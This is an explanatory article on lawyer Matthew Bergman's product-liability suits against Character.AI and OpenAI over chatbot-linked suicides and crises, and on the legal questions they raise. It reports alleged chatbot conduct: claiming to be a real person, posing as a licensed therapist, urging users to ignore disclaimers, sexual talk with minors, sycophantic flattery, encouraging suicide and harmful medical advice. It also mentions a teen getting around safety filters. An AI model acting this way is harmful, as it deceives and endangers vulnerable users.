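# Matthew Bergman's public statements and arguments about AI companion chatbots

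## Matthew Bergman and the lawsuits behind the statements

Matthew Bergman is an American product-liability lawyer and the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC), which sues technology companies on behalf of injured users and their families. Since October 2024 the firm has brought at least seventeen suits over chatbots, five against Character.AI and twelve against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In nine of these suits, the person who used the chatbot had died. Bergman argues that a chatbot built to imitate a human relationship is a defective product, and that the company behind it should pay for the harm. He has made this case in press statements, in interviews, on a podcast and before the US Senate, usually while he was suing the companies he discussed.

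### Career

Bergman gave the fullest account of his career to the Senate Commerce Committee in *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman* (Bergman, 2026). He said his first legal job was with Diarmuid O'Scannlain, a judge on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He then clerked for two years for Judge Bobby Baldock of the Tenth Circuit. After that, he worked at a large national firm for companies facing environmental liabilities, before spending 25 years suing over toxic exposures for veterans and retired construction workers with lung cancer and other illnesses.

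Two events in 2021 turned Bergman towards technology, though he admits to being an unlikely person for such work, someone "dragged kicking and screaming into the computer age". The first was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaking internal documents and testifying to the same Senate committee that social media companies were disregarding harm to children. Bergman told the senators that the misconduct in those documents was far worse than anything in his earlier cases. The second was a Ninth Circuit ruling, *Lemmon v. Snap*. Parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the judges let the suit proceed because the parents objected to the company's own design rather than to anything a user had posted. Bergman and his colleagues based what he calls "a very narrow legal theory" on the ruling, and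 he founded SMVLC that November.

The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) credits Bergman with recovering over $1 billion for clients across his career. It says it aims to use product liability to make companies put consumer safety at the front of their economic calculations. The reasoning is that companies will change unsafe designs if they have to pay enough in damages.

### Character.AI and ChatGPT

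A companion chatbot is a program that holds open-ended conversations the way a friend, partner or fictional character would. Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, lets users talk to ready-made or user-created chatbots modelled on famous people and characters, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The families suing the company say that familiar figures from anime, Harry Potter and Marvel drew their children in, and that emojis, typos and emotional language made the chatbots seem human.

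ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI offers it as a general assistant. The people in SMVLC's first seven suits against the company started out using it for things like schoolwork, recipes and work emails. Their lawyers say it changed with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which added lasting memory, imitations of empathy and a tendency to agree with whatever the user felt. Zane Shamblin, a Texas graduate student who later died by suicide, used ChatGPT before and after the change. When he asked the earlier version how it was going, its reply began "Hello! I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings", according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). After GPT-4o arrived, its replies to him included slang and terms of endearment. Bergman calls this a product "designed to blur the line between tool and companion".

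The plaintiffs suing Character.AI don't need to prove that it sold companionship, while those suing OpenAI first have to show that the company built companionship into a general-purpose tool, and then that this companionship caused the harm.

### The legal terms

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by unsafe products. A plaintiff can usually sue under several of its theories at once, and the theories differ in what the plaintiff has to prove.

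Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the evidence is about the company's conduct. SMVLC's allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week, to release GPT-4o before a Google product, is most relevant to negligence. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove a lack of care, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so a company that tested diligently can still lose.

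A design defect is a danger that a product's design builds into every copy. Kristie Carrier, an SMVLC client whose daughter died by suicide in 2025, compares ChatGPT to the first cars, which had no seatbelts (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026) has her full statement). A maker is liable for failure to warn if it didn't tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Carrier also claims failure to warn, saying OpenAI gave no warning about psychological dependence.

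Section 230, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. Bergman told the Senate that its text contains no sweeping immunity and that judges created one, beginning with a 1997 appeals ruling in favour of America Online. The Ninth Circuit's test, which Judge O'Scannlain wrote in *Barnes v. Yahoo*, is whether a claim requires the court to treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of someone else's content. Bergman frames the claim so that the answer is no, because the parents object to the design, whoever wrote the posts. This doesn't always work. In a case against Meta, the Fourth Circuit threw out product-liability and negligence claims because it found them "inextricably intertwined" with publishing.

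Section 230 looks like a weaker shield for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies. (Character.AI is slightly messier than ChatGPT here, since another user may have written the character's profile.)

### The Garcia case

Bergman's first chatbot suit was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Tech Justice Law's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices* describes it as the first attempt to hold Character.AI accountable for its design. Megan Garcia, a lawyer, says that her son Sewell Setzer III was a sociable boy who did well at school until 2023, when he quit the basketball team, let his grades slip and shut himself in his room. His family found him a tutor and a therapist. He died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. Garcia says she discovered his relationship with a chatbot modelled on Daenerys Targaryen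 from *Game of Thrones* only after his death. She alleges that the conversations were sexually explicit, that a chatbot posed as a licensed therapist, and that the replies encouraged her son when he wrote about suicide.

Garcia's lawyers put screenshots in the complaint, so some of the wording is fairly easy to establish. Causation is harder to establish because Garcia attributes her son's withdrawal to the app, but a defendant could argue that it was a sign that something else was wrong. Google, which Garcia also sued, said through a spokesman that it was a separate company and had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. A federal judge let the product-liability claims go forward in May 2025, and the parties settled before trial.

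### The suits since 2024

The Texas suit that followed *Garcia* two months later reused many of its arguments, according to techyes' *Character ai lawsuit teen harmful messages mental health* (2024). SMVLC usually partners with Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project), a litigation and advocacy group. Everything in the "harm claimed" column is an allegation.

| Filed | Suit | Defendants | Court | Harm claimed | Co-counsel |
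|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Garcia* | Character Technologies, its founders, Google's parent Alphabet | Federal, Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Tech Justice Law |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families | Character.AI, Google | Federal, Texas | Sexual abuse of minors by chatbot; encouragement of self-harm and violence | Tech Justice Law |
| September 2025 | Three suits: Peralta, "T.S.", "Nina" | Character Technologies, its founders, Google, Alphabet | Federal, Colorado (two) and New York (one) | Suicide of a 13-year-old; a suicide attempt; sexual conversations with minors | McKool Smith |
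| November 2025 | Seven suits: Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Ceccanti, Irwin, Madden, Brooks | OpenAI, its CEO Sam Altman | California state, Los Angeles (four) and San Francisco (three) | Four suicides; three cases of delusion or psychological crisis | Tech Justice Law; also the Lanier Law Firm in Shamblin |
| May 2026 | Nelson | OpenAI | California state, San Francisco | Fatal accidental overdose after medical advice | Tech Justice Law; a Yale Law School clinic |
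| June 2026 | Carrier | OpenAI, Altman | California state, San Francisco | Suicide | Tech Justice Law; Susman Godfrey |
| July 2026 | Lines | OpenAI, Altman | California state, San Francisco | Suicide attempt during a manic episode | Tech Justice Law |
| July 2026 | Winters | OpenAI, Altman | California state, San Francisco | Near-fatal blood clot after advice against seeking care | Tech Justice Law |
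| October 2026 | Habib | OpenAI | California state, San Francisco | Suicide of a 15-year-old | Tech Justice Law |

The five suits against Character.AI all concern minors, but most of the suits against OpenAI concern adults. Fortune (2025) counted six adults, two of them aged 48, and one teenager in the November 2025 group. Bergman's argument has to change for adults, because much of what he told the Senate about harm rests on the immaturity of the adolescent brain. For them, he has argued instead that GPT-4o was built to entangle people emotionally "regardless of age, gender, or background".

 

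Speaking for Michael Lines, a plaintiff with bipolar disorder, Bergman said in a statement that OpenAI "didn't just ignore Michael's disability — it used it against him" (So, 2026, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death*).

The Nelson and Winters suits extend the argument to medical advice. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, Bergman says ChatGPT gave advice with the authority of someone Sam Nelson thought he could trust. This is still a claim about a machine that seems human, but the trust at issue is the kind people place in a doctor, and a court could accept the claim without accepting any claim about companionship. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that the exchanges took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available and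 that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

Bergman speaks for only some of the families suing over chatbots. SMVLC was co-counsel in just one of the three suits that Tech Justice Law filed against OpenAI in October 2026, Habib (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Other firms brought the November 2026 suit over Google's Gemini (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026). California has gathered many of the OpenAI cases into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The proceeding included 12 suits in June 2026 and, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), 33 by December.

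### The statements and Bergman's interest in them

Most of Bergman's statements on chatbots are short quotations in press releases announcing a suit. In the one for *Garcia*, which set the tone for the others, Bergman called Character.AI "a dangerous and deceptively designed product that manipulated and abused Megan Garcia's son", and said that its developers "intentionally marketed a harmful product to children" and refused to provide basic protections. He did not qualify these claims with "allegedly". The statement closely follows the lawsuit, with a design-defect claim in everyday language first, then claims about what the developers knew and failed to do.

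The Senate testimony is long and full of case law, but its main subject is social media. Bergman has more room to explain his reasoning in interviews and on the podcast. The complaints are still one side's account, but they deserve somewhat more weight on the facts than the press quotations, because a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation.

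Bergman also has money at stake. SMVLC takes ChatGPT cases on contingency, so clients pay no attorney fees upfront and the firm keeps a percentage of any settlement or verdict, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm (2026)*. The firm's 2025 press releases end by inviting other families to get in touch, so they help recruit clients as well as inform the public. Bergman told the senators that he wanted reform so that "attorneys like me are no longer needed", but a narrower Section 230 would, at least at first, let more of his suits proceed. These incentives don't make his claims false, and he has a reason to pick cases with good evidence because a contingency lawyer who loses earns no fee.

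The wording does depend on the occasion. On its page for prospective clients, the firm cautions that "Filing a lawsuit does not establish that OpenAI is liable", but its press releases don't include this caution. After the Character.AI settlements, SMVLC and the company issued a joint statement, quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, that praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.) Character.AI may have changed that much since Bergman called its product dangerous and deceptive, but a press release issued with a complaint and a joint statement issued with a settlement are both weak evidence of how the company behaved.

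## The argument that companion chatbots are defective products

Bergman explained the reasoning behind his press quotations in two longer conversations. One was an episode of his firm's podcast, Social Media Victims Law Center's *When AI Hurts* (2025), recorded with Laura Marquez-Garrett, an SMVLC attorney who works on the chatbot suits with him. The other was a spring 2026 interview for CrisisTalk, a mental-health publication, with its editor, Stephanie Hepburn, in *California Jury Finds Meta and Google Liable in Social Media Addiction Case*. Bergman and Marquez-Garrett don't always make the same argument, and one of their differences turns out to matter a lot. (The podcast transcript also prints one long stretch twice and swaps some lines between the speakers, so a few remarks can't be pinned on either of them.)

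### The product and its defect

Bergman starts from the claim that Character.AI is a product, which he says "isn't controversial" because its founders describe it as one. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the company disputed this in *Garcia*, arguing that product liability law does not cover a service or intangible ideas, and that the judge let the claims proceed only so far as they concerned defects in the app.

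TIME's profile of Bergman, *The Lawyer Suing Social-Media Companies On Behalf of Kids* (2025), reports a broader objection from Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University. Goldman says product liability was made for physical things, like exploding Coke bottles, and that platforms cannot prevent online harms, so the risk would be "legally unmanageable". His point about prevention is much weaker for a chatbot, because its maker controls the model. Courts also seem to be moving Bergman's way on whether product liability is limited to physical things. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor quoted in University at Buffalo's *Can Instagram ruin your life?* (2026), sees a "growing willingness" by courts to apply the old doctrines to software.

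Bergman then compares the app to a car. He says nobody would release a car whose brakes failed one time in ten, and nobody should release a product to children that predictably leads to suicide or abuse. Marquez-Garrett uses a figure of one in a thousand instead. Both numbers are illustrations, and neither lawyer offers a failure rate for chatbots.

The brake comparison also fits the pleadings rather badly. Failing brakes are a malfunction, but Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Allan Brooks, one of the November 2025 plaintiffs, says that what happened to him was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" and attributes it to deliberate design choices. Cigarettes would be a closer comparison, since they do harm while working as intended, and Bergman does compare social media to them.

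Bergman alleges that companion chatbots are defective because they imitate people. He says that a chatbot will answer "Yes, I'm real" when a user asks. If the user wants a psychotherapist, it will invent one with a name, a degree and an internship. If the user points to the on-screen notice that this is only a character, it will tell them to ignore the notice. Marquez-Garrett also cites smaller details, such as the typing bubble and sentences that begin "When I was a kid". The firm's guide for parents, Social Media Victims Law Center's *AI Chatbot Companions* (2026), adds lasting memory and customisable personalities to the list.

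Bergman thinks adolescents are especially vulnerable because they crave approval and are still learning how to get on with other people. A chatbot that always soothes them takes away the chance to practice. He also says that even benign conversations are damaging, because they replace human connection with a synthetic one. That claim is much broader than any of the lawsuits requires, and he gave no evidence for it on the podcast. Marquez-Garrett focuses on children's ability to tell fact from fantasy, and says some of these children stopped believing in Santa Claus only a couple of years ago.

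In his best-known comparison, Bergman says that if an adult sexted with a child the way Character.AI's product does, "that adult would likely be in jail". Marquez-Garrett says that she and Bergman told chatbots they were children and the chatbots still responded sexually. She also says that police turned parents away because no human had done anything.

The comparison conveys how serious the alleged conduct is, but it does little to prove a design defect. A person's state of mind usually matters in criminal law but not in strict liability. Marquez-Garrett's phrase for the chatbot, "the perfect predator", even shifts attention away from the people she is suing. Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, is more careful. She told Hughes (2025), in *Can close connections with AI chatbots harm kids?*, that there is no independent being at work, only "design decisions made by developers".

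### Two tests for a design defect

American courts mostly use two tests for a design defect, and the preferred test varies by state. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the parties usually argue about whether the maker could have used a safer alternative at reasonable cost.

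California, where SMVLC has filed all of its suits against OpenAI, allows either test. Its courts use the consumer expectations test only for dangers that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. Under the risk-benefit test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Florida, where Garcia sued, relies mainly on the consumer expectations test.

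If a chatbot tells a 13-year-old that it is a real person, the company would argue under the consumer-expectations test that the child chose a fictional character from a menu and that anyone would expect it to stay in character. Character.AI told Hughes that it makes "AI entertainment" rather than companions, and that it displays prominent disclaimers that the character is not a real person. The child's family would reply that no ordinary parent expects a product to contradict its own safety notice. The family probably has the better argument, and its case is stronger still for the invented therapist, since a child looking for help may not be playing a game.

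The risk-utility test looks even more favourable to the family. The safer alternative is a chatbot that breaks character when a user sincerely asks what it is. This is feasible, since before GPT-4o, ChatGPT told Zane Shamblin that it was just a computer program. Character.AI said in March 2025 that it already ran a separate, more restrictive model for users under 18, so it could have limited the change to children. The change would make the chatbot somewhat less immersive. The model would sometimes mistake a line in a story for a sincere question, but that would only spoil the scene.

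The family still has to show that the false answer caused the injury, and Marquez-Garrett's argument makes that harder. Bergman says the danger is that children come to believe the chatbot is real, but Marquez-Garrett says children fall in love with it even when they know it is a bot. If she's right, an honest answer might not have prevented the injury, and the family would need to challenge broader features of the chatbot, such as its affection, constant agreement and round-the-clock availability.

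A safer alternative to all of that is harder to describe. Bergman told Hepburn that emulating human relationships may be "inherently dangerous" and that perhaps chatbots shouldn't do it at all. A company would answer that a companion chatbot without the companionship is a different product, not a safer version of the same one. It would also point to benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. So the defect that may have caused most of the harm is much harder to prove than the easiest one, which may have caused little of it.

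### The comparison with social media

When Hepburn asked how chatbots resemble social media, Bergman said that in both cases companies try "to hook people for their economic gain". He described social media as part of an "attention economy", in which more time on the app means more advertising sold, and chatbots as part of an "intimacy economy", which he considers much more pernicious. He said that as users become more emotionally attached, the company learns more about what drives their purchases and gains more ways to manipulate them.

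Jain used the phrase in March 2025, about a year before Bergman's interview, when she described a shift from an attention economy to "an intimacy economy, or relationship economy." As evidence, she told Hughes that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had boasted of Character.AI users averaging two hours a day, and that some families reported six to eight. Hours of use are a measure of attention, so the two economies may be less separate than the phrase implies. Bergman cited no company document for the claim about purchases. The motive he describes could explain why a company would want users to be attached, but it explains a suicide less well, since a company gains nothing from losing a user that way. He would have to argue that the deaths were a foreseeable by-product, which is roughly what the complaints allege.

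His other distinction is stronger. On social media, a stranger often supplies the harmful message or video, and the platform can blame the stranger. With a chatbot, Bergman said, "there is no third party involved". The absence of a third party removes one link from the causal chain and much of the Section 230 defence. But the user still writes half of every conversation, and OpenAI has stressed this heavily in court.

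### The comparison with asbestos

Bergman spent most of his career on asbestos, and in a 2024 Guardian interview reprinted by the Taipei Times (2024) he said that the evidence against social media companies made him think "this really was asbestos all over again". He saw a ubiquitous product that people first took to be a very good thing, a cause-and-effect relationship between the product and a disease, and internal documents showing that the companies knew. Elsewhere he compared the leaked Facebook files to the Sumner Simpson Papers, which helped to prove the asbestos industry's cover-up, according to a critical profile in Pirate Wires. He also said that social media companies make asbestos executives look like Boy Scouts. (An anonymous source at Meta told Pirate Wires that Bergman was an "ambulance chaser".)

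All of these remarks are about social media. As late as May 2026, he appeared on the Opening Arguments podcast episode *Is Social Media the Asbestos of the Internet?* (2026), and he does not seem to have publicly extended the comparison to chatbots. The comparison is still worth testing on chatbots, because he learned product liability from asbestos cases and brought the same method to his later work.

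The claim that companies concealed what they knew might carry over from social media to chatbots, but the public evidence is thin so far. For social media, Bergman can quote Meta's own files, which he got through years of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. *Garcia* settled before a jury could see anything similar. Bergman told Hepburn that researchers at Google Brain warned in 2020 about machines that imitate people and lost their jobs after reporting on it. Two of the researchers he seems to mean, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, went on to publish their warning. A public warning helps show that a company should have known of a danger, which is enough for a failure-to-warn claim, but it is poor evidence of a cover-up.

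The comparison with asbestos is weakest on proof of causation. Asbestos causes almost all cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, so the diagnosis itself is strong evidence of the cause. Suicide usually has several causes, and the death itself doesn't show what they were. Bergman could reply that many of his old clients had lung cancer, which smoking also causes, and that courts let them recover damages by showing that asbestos was a substantial factor rather than the only one. California juries use the same standard, and the jury that found against Meta and Google in March 2026 applied it to depression. But the lung-cancer cases were supported by strong epidemiological evidence. Pirate Wires objects to Bergman's comparison partly because it compares social media to products that raise the risk of lung cancer five to ten times. No study gives a similar figure for chatbots and suicide.

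Chatbot plaintiffs can prove exposure more easily than a construction worker who had to reconstruct which dust he had breathed decades earlier, because a chatbot keeps a dated record of every word.

### The companies' answer on causation

OpenAI made its fullest public reply in a case brought by Jay Edelson rather than Bergman. Edelson represents the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. In its November 2025 response, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said Raine told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it,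 and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI also argued that Raine broke its terms of use and deliberately got around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The filing attributes the harm at least partly to his failure to heed warnings and to the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports. In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the family's complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

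The history of suicidal thoughts is the most serious of these points. If someone was already in danger, a death during heavy chatbot use could have happened without the chatbot. Bergman usually tries to prove harm by showing that a child was healthy before using the app and troubled afterward, which does not work for a user who was already unwell. The warning about selective quotation is also fair, and it applies to SMVLC's complaints as much as to the Raines'.

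The 100 referrals help OpenAI by showing that ChatGPT had safeguards, but they also suggest that the system detected signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Edelson said that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In California, a user's own carelessness normally reduces the damages in a product case without defeating the claim.

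Bergman answers the argument from earlier illness with a point he developed against Meta. He said on the podcast of Children and Screens, a research organisation he advises, that the defence in the Los Angeles trial was essentially that the plaintiff had a bad mother and a broken family. His side produced an internal Meta study which found that children with existing mental health problems were more likely to become addicted and to be harmed. On that evidence, vulnerability is a reason to hold the company responsible, because it knew who was most at risk. Similarly, the law requires defendants to take their victims as they find them, but this helps only once a plaintiff has shown that the product caused some of the harm. No comparable study from a chatbot company has come out in these suits.

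A separate defence is that the company could not have foreseen the harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about a user who wrote openly about suicide.

### Research on chatbots and mental health

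Even psychiatrists who want the lawsuits to succeed expect causation to be hard to prove. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), Allen Frances calls litigation the only hope of making the industry responsible. But Joseph Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, says there is no robust research on how chatbots affect psychological functioning, so experts will have to argue causation case by case. He compares this to the long dispute over cannabis and psychosis, where it is hard to tell whether the drug brings on the illness or people who are falling ill use more cannabis.

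In the largest experiment so far, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This is the finding that best supports Bergman's argument, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this study also cannot establish that heavier use caused these outcomes. The study included no minors, and suicide was not among its outcomes.

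Perlis and colleagues surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026) and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. This may be because depressed people turn to chatbots more. Even if chatbots caused the entire difference, they would account for less than a quarter of the cases among daily users, and a civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. A survey like this therefore can't prove causation in an individual lawsuit on its own, and most of the evidence would have to come from chat logs and expert witnesses.

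The number of users makes it harder still to infer anything from the deaths alone. Social Media Victims Law Center cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. At that rate, most teenagers who die by suicide would have tried one even if the apps were harmless. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With some 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week. Even a small effect, in either direction, would involve a lot of people, though the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed any of them.

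Bergman told Children and Screens that the best science on social media is in the companies' own files, and that neutral researchers should have access to usage data instead of relying on what people remember. This seems right for chatbots as well, and access to the data would help whichever side is correct.

### ChatGPT, adults and plain information

Bergman told Hepburn that chatbots are "less pernicious" when they simply provide information, and that they are then unlikely to cause severe mental health harm. He does worry that they may make people intellectually lazy. This concession matters because most people go to ChatGPT for information, and his firm has sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, more often than it has sued Character.AI.

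In the suits over suicide and delusion, the concession is consistent with his case, which blames the friendlier manner introduced with GPT-4o. The consumer-expectations test may help these plaintiffs more than it helps the families suing Character.AI. Someone who opens an app full of fictional characters expects a character, but an adult who wants help with work emails has no reason to expect an emotional attachment. The safer alternative is also easier to identify, because OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 for being too flattering.

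The adult cases also fit poorly with Bergman's own comparison of children and asbestos workers. He told the Taipei Times that his asbestos clients at least understood that they might have to do dangerous work to feed their families, while children lack the reasoning to weigh such risks. By that logic, an adult who talks to a chatbot for hours has more responsibility for the result than a child does. Marquez-Garrett says the products are "dangerous for everyone" and mentions press reports of adults losing touch with reality. Those reports show that this may happen, but not how often.

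The medical suits fit Bergman's argument less well. The plaintiff in the July 2026 blood-clot case is a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT often mixed its bad medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The spiritual guidance at least resembles the companionship that Bergman objects to. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly drew up for tapering off the drug that kept her alive. If the allegation is true, the danger was the information itself, and a colder, more machine-like ChatGPT could have given the same schedule. Bergman's concession covers only mental health, so these cases don't contradict it, but they need a different defect, such as giving individual dosing advice at all.

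Fang and colleagues' experiment also complicates Bergman's distinction between information and intimacy. People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to open-ended ones. Among heavy users, non-personal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Bergman's distinction would predict something closer to the opposite, though this is one study of adults using ChatGPT for a month and shouldn't count for too much.

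## Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Almost everything Bergman calls a defect in a chatbot reaches the user as words. The companies can therefore argue, as asbestos makers could not, that he is suing over speech protected by the First Amendment. Bergman has dealt with a version of this problem since 2021, when Section 230 forced him to find a way to sue social media companies without suing over what people posted.

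### Design instead of content

Bergman told Hepburn that before SMVLC began its work, courts routinely dismissed suits over child sexual abuse and drug dealing on social media because third-party content had played some part in the harm. He decided to sue over features instead, such as endless scrolling, likes, streaks, geolocation and the algorithm that chooses what a child sees next. The theory is that these features harm children regardless of which posts they see, and that the company could fix the features without deleting any posts.

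Bergman relies heavily on Chief Judge Robert Katzmann's dissent in *Force v. Facebook*. In that case, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Section 230 covers the use of algorithms to arrange other people's posts. Katzmann disagreed because Facebook could change its algorithms, or stop using them, without altering any posts. Bergman also cites newer rulings from the Fifth and Ninth Circuits that third-party content somewhere in the chain of events is not enough for immunity. The Fourth Circuit's decision for Meta supports the opposite view, so his method still works better in some courts than in others.

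Section 230 is much less of an obstacle with a chatbot. Bergman calls a conversation with one "first-party content with a machine". The statute covers only information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. According to Rinkerman, Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over her husband's death in the Florida State University shooting, uses that definition against the company. OpenAI could object that its model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompts steered it, but it would have difficulty showing that anyone else wrote the replies.

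Bergman's argument that a chatbot's words are the company's own also helps the companies under the First Amendment, because OpenAI, for example, can try to claim those words as its speech. Bergman quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that platforms accept responsibility for their websites when that brings constitutional protection and disclaim it when it could bring liability. Bergman does roughly the reverse, treating a chatbot's words as the company's under Section 230 and as nobody's under the First Amendment. Making both claims is awkward, but they are compatible because Section 230 depends on who created the information, while the First Amendment depends on whether it is expression.

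### The K.G.M. verdict

Bergman's method had its biggest success in March 2026. He was one of the lawyers for K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. A Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The jurors awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Bergman told Hepburn that they also found malice. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, which was the first of several test cases, or bellwethers, from a group of several thousand.

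Bergman said the case matters for AI companies because "it focuses on the conduct, not the content". He argued that if a company designs an algorithm to be addictive, it doesn't matter what the algorithm shows a child, so long as it keeps the child hooked.

This argument applies well to some parts of a chatbot, such as an app's failure to check users' ages, which is a flaw whatever the conversation is about. It applies poorly to the replies. On social media, the company builds the feed and strangers write the posts, so Bergman can sue over the feed without suing over the posts. With a chatbot, the company's design also produces the words. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, the danger is in what it wrote, and a different reply from the same app might have helped.

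The verdict also rests on negligence, so it doesn't settle whether an app is a product, and it binds no other court. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn it or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. ABC News reported that the defendants objected many times during the five-week trial to questions that strayed towards content. The appeal may well depend on how cleanly the lawyers separated content from design.

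### Bergman's First Amendment argument

In his Senate testimony, Bergman uses the example of a bookstore to explain the difference between speech and conduct. He says that nobody can hold the store liable for what is in a book it sells. He then describes a publisher that targets children, builds the bookstore like a casino, interrupts their lessons and sleep with notifications about new books, and floods them with disturbing material so that they never leave. Bergman says that the First Amendment does not protect this conduct, because general laws about reasonable care can apply to a business even if they incidentally affect speech.

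The example fits social media fairly well, although it still depends on content, since few parents would sue a publisher for deluging their children with algebra. It fits chatbots less well because a company whose model writes the replies looks more like the author of the book than the owner of the shop, and Bergman has just said that the book's contents are off limits.

He therefore also needs to argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech at all. He told the senators that AI-driven algorithms are lines of code that respond to variables "without any underlying cognitive process or communicative intent". He cites the law professors Tim Wu and Helen Norton, and a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett wrote that if people decide to remove posts backing a certain candidate, the First Amendment protects that choice even when an algorithm does most of the deleting.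 She thought the answer might be different if the algorithm just gives each user whatever it predicts they will like, or if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what counts as "hateful". She left that question open, and it concerned moderating posts rather than writing replies.

Bergman's lawsuits make this argument harder for him because they allege that companies deliberately built their chatbots to be warm, agreeable and humanlike. If so, people did make choices about how the chatbots talk, even though nobody approved each sentence. Bergman accepts that engineers can build an editorial judgment into an algorithm, for example by ranking pro-Ukrainian posts above pro-Russian ones. A company could argue that training a chatbot to be kind is the same sort of judgment.

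His fallback argument is that the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech. He told Hepburn that people can sue over defamation, and that an employer can't excuse a hostile workplace because the racist abuse was verbal. The argument is strongest for sexual conversations with children, since material that is obscene for minors isn't protected, although not every romantic exchange would meet that standard. The law on encouraging suicide is less settled. Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. Minnesota's highest court upheld a ban on assisting suicide but struck down the part that banned encouraging or advising it.

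Bergman's last category, manipulative speech, is the weakest. He says a growing number of scholars want an exception for it, which suggests that courts haven't made one. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to create a similar exception for violent video games sold to children.

### The case for protecting chatbot output

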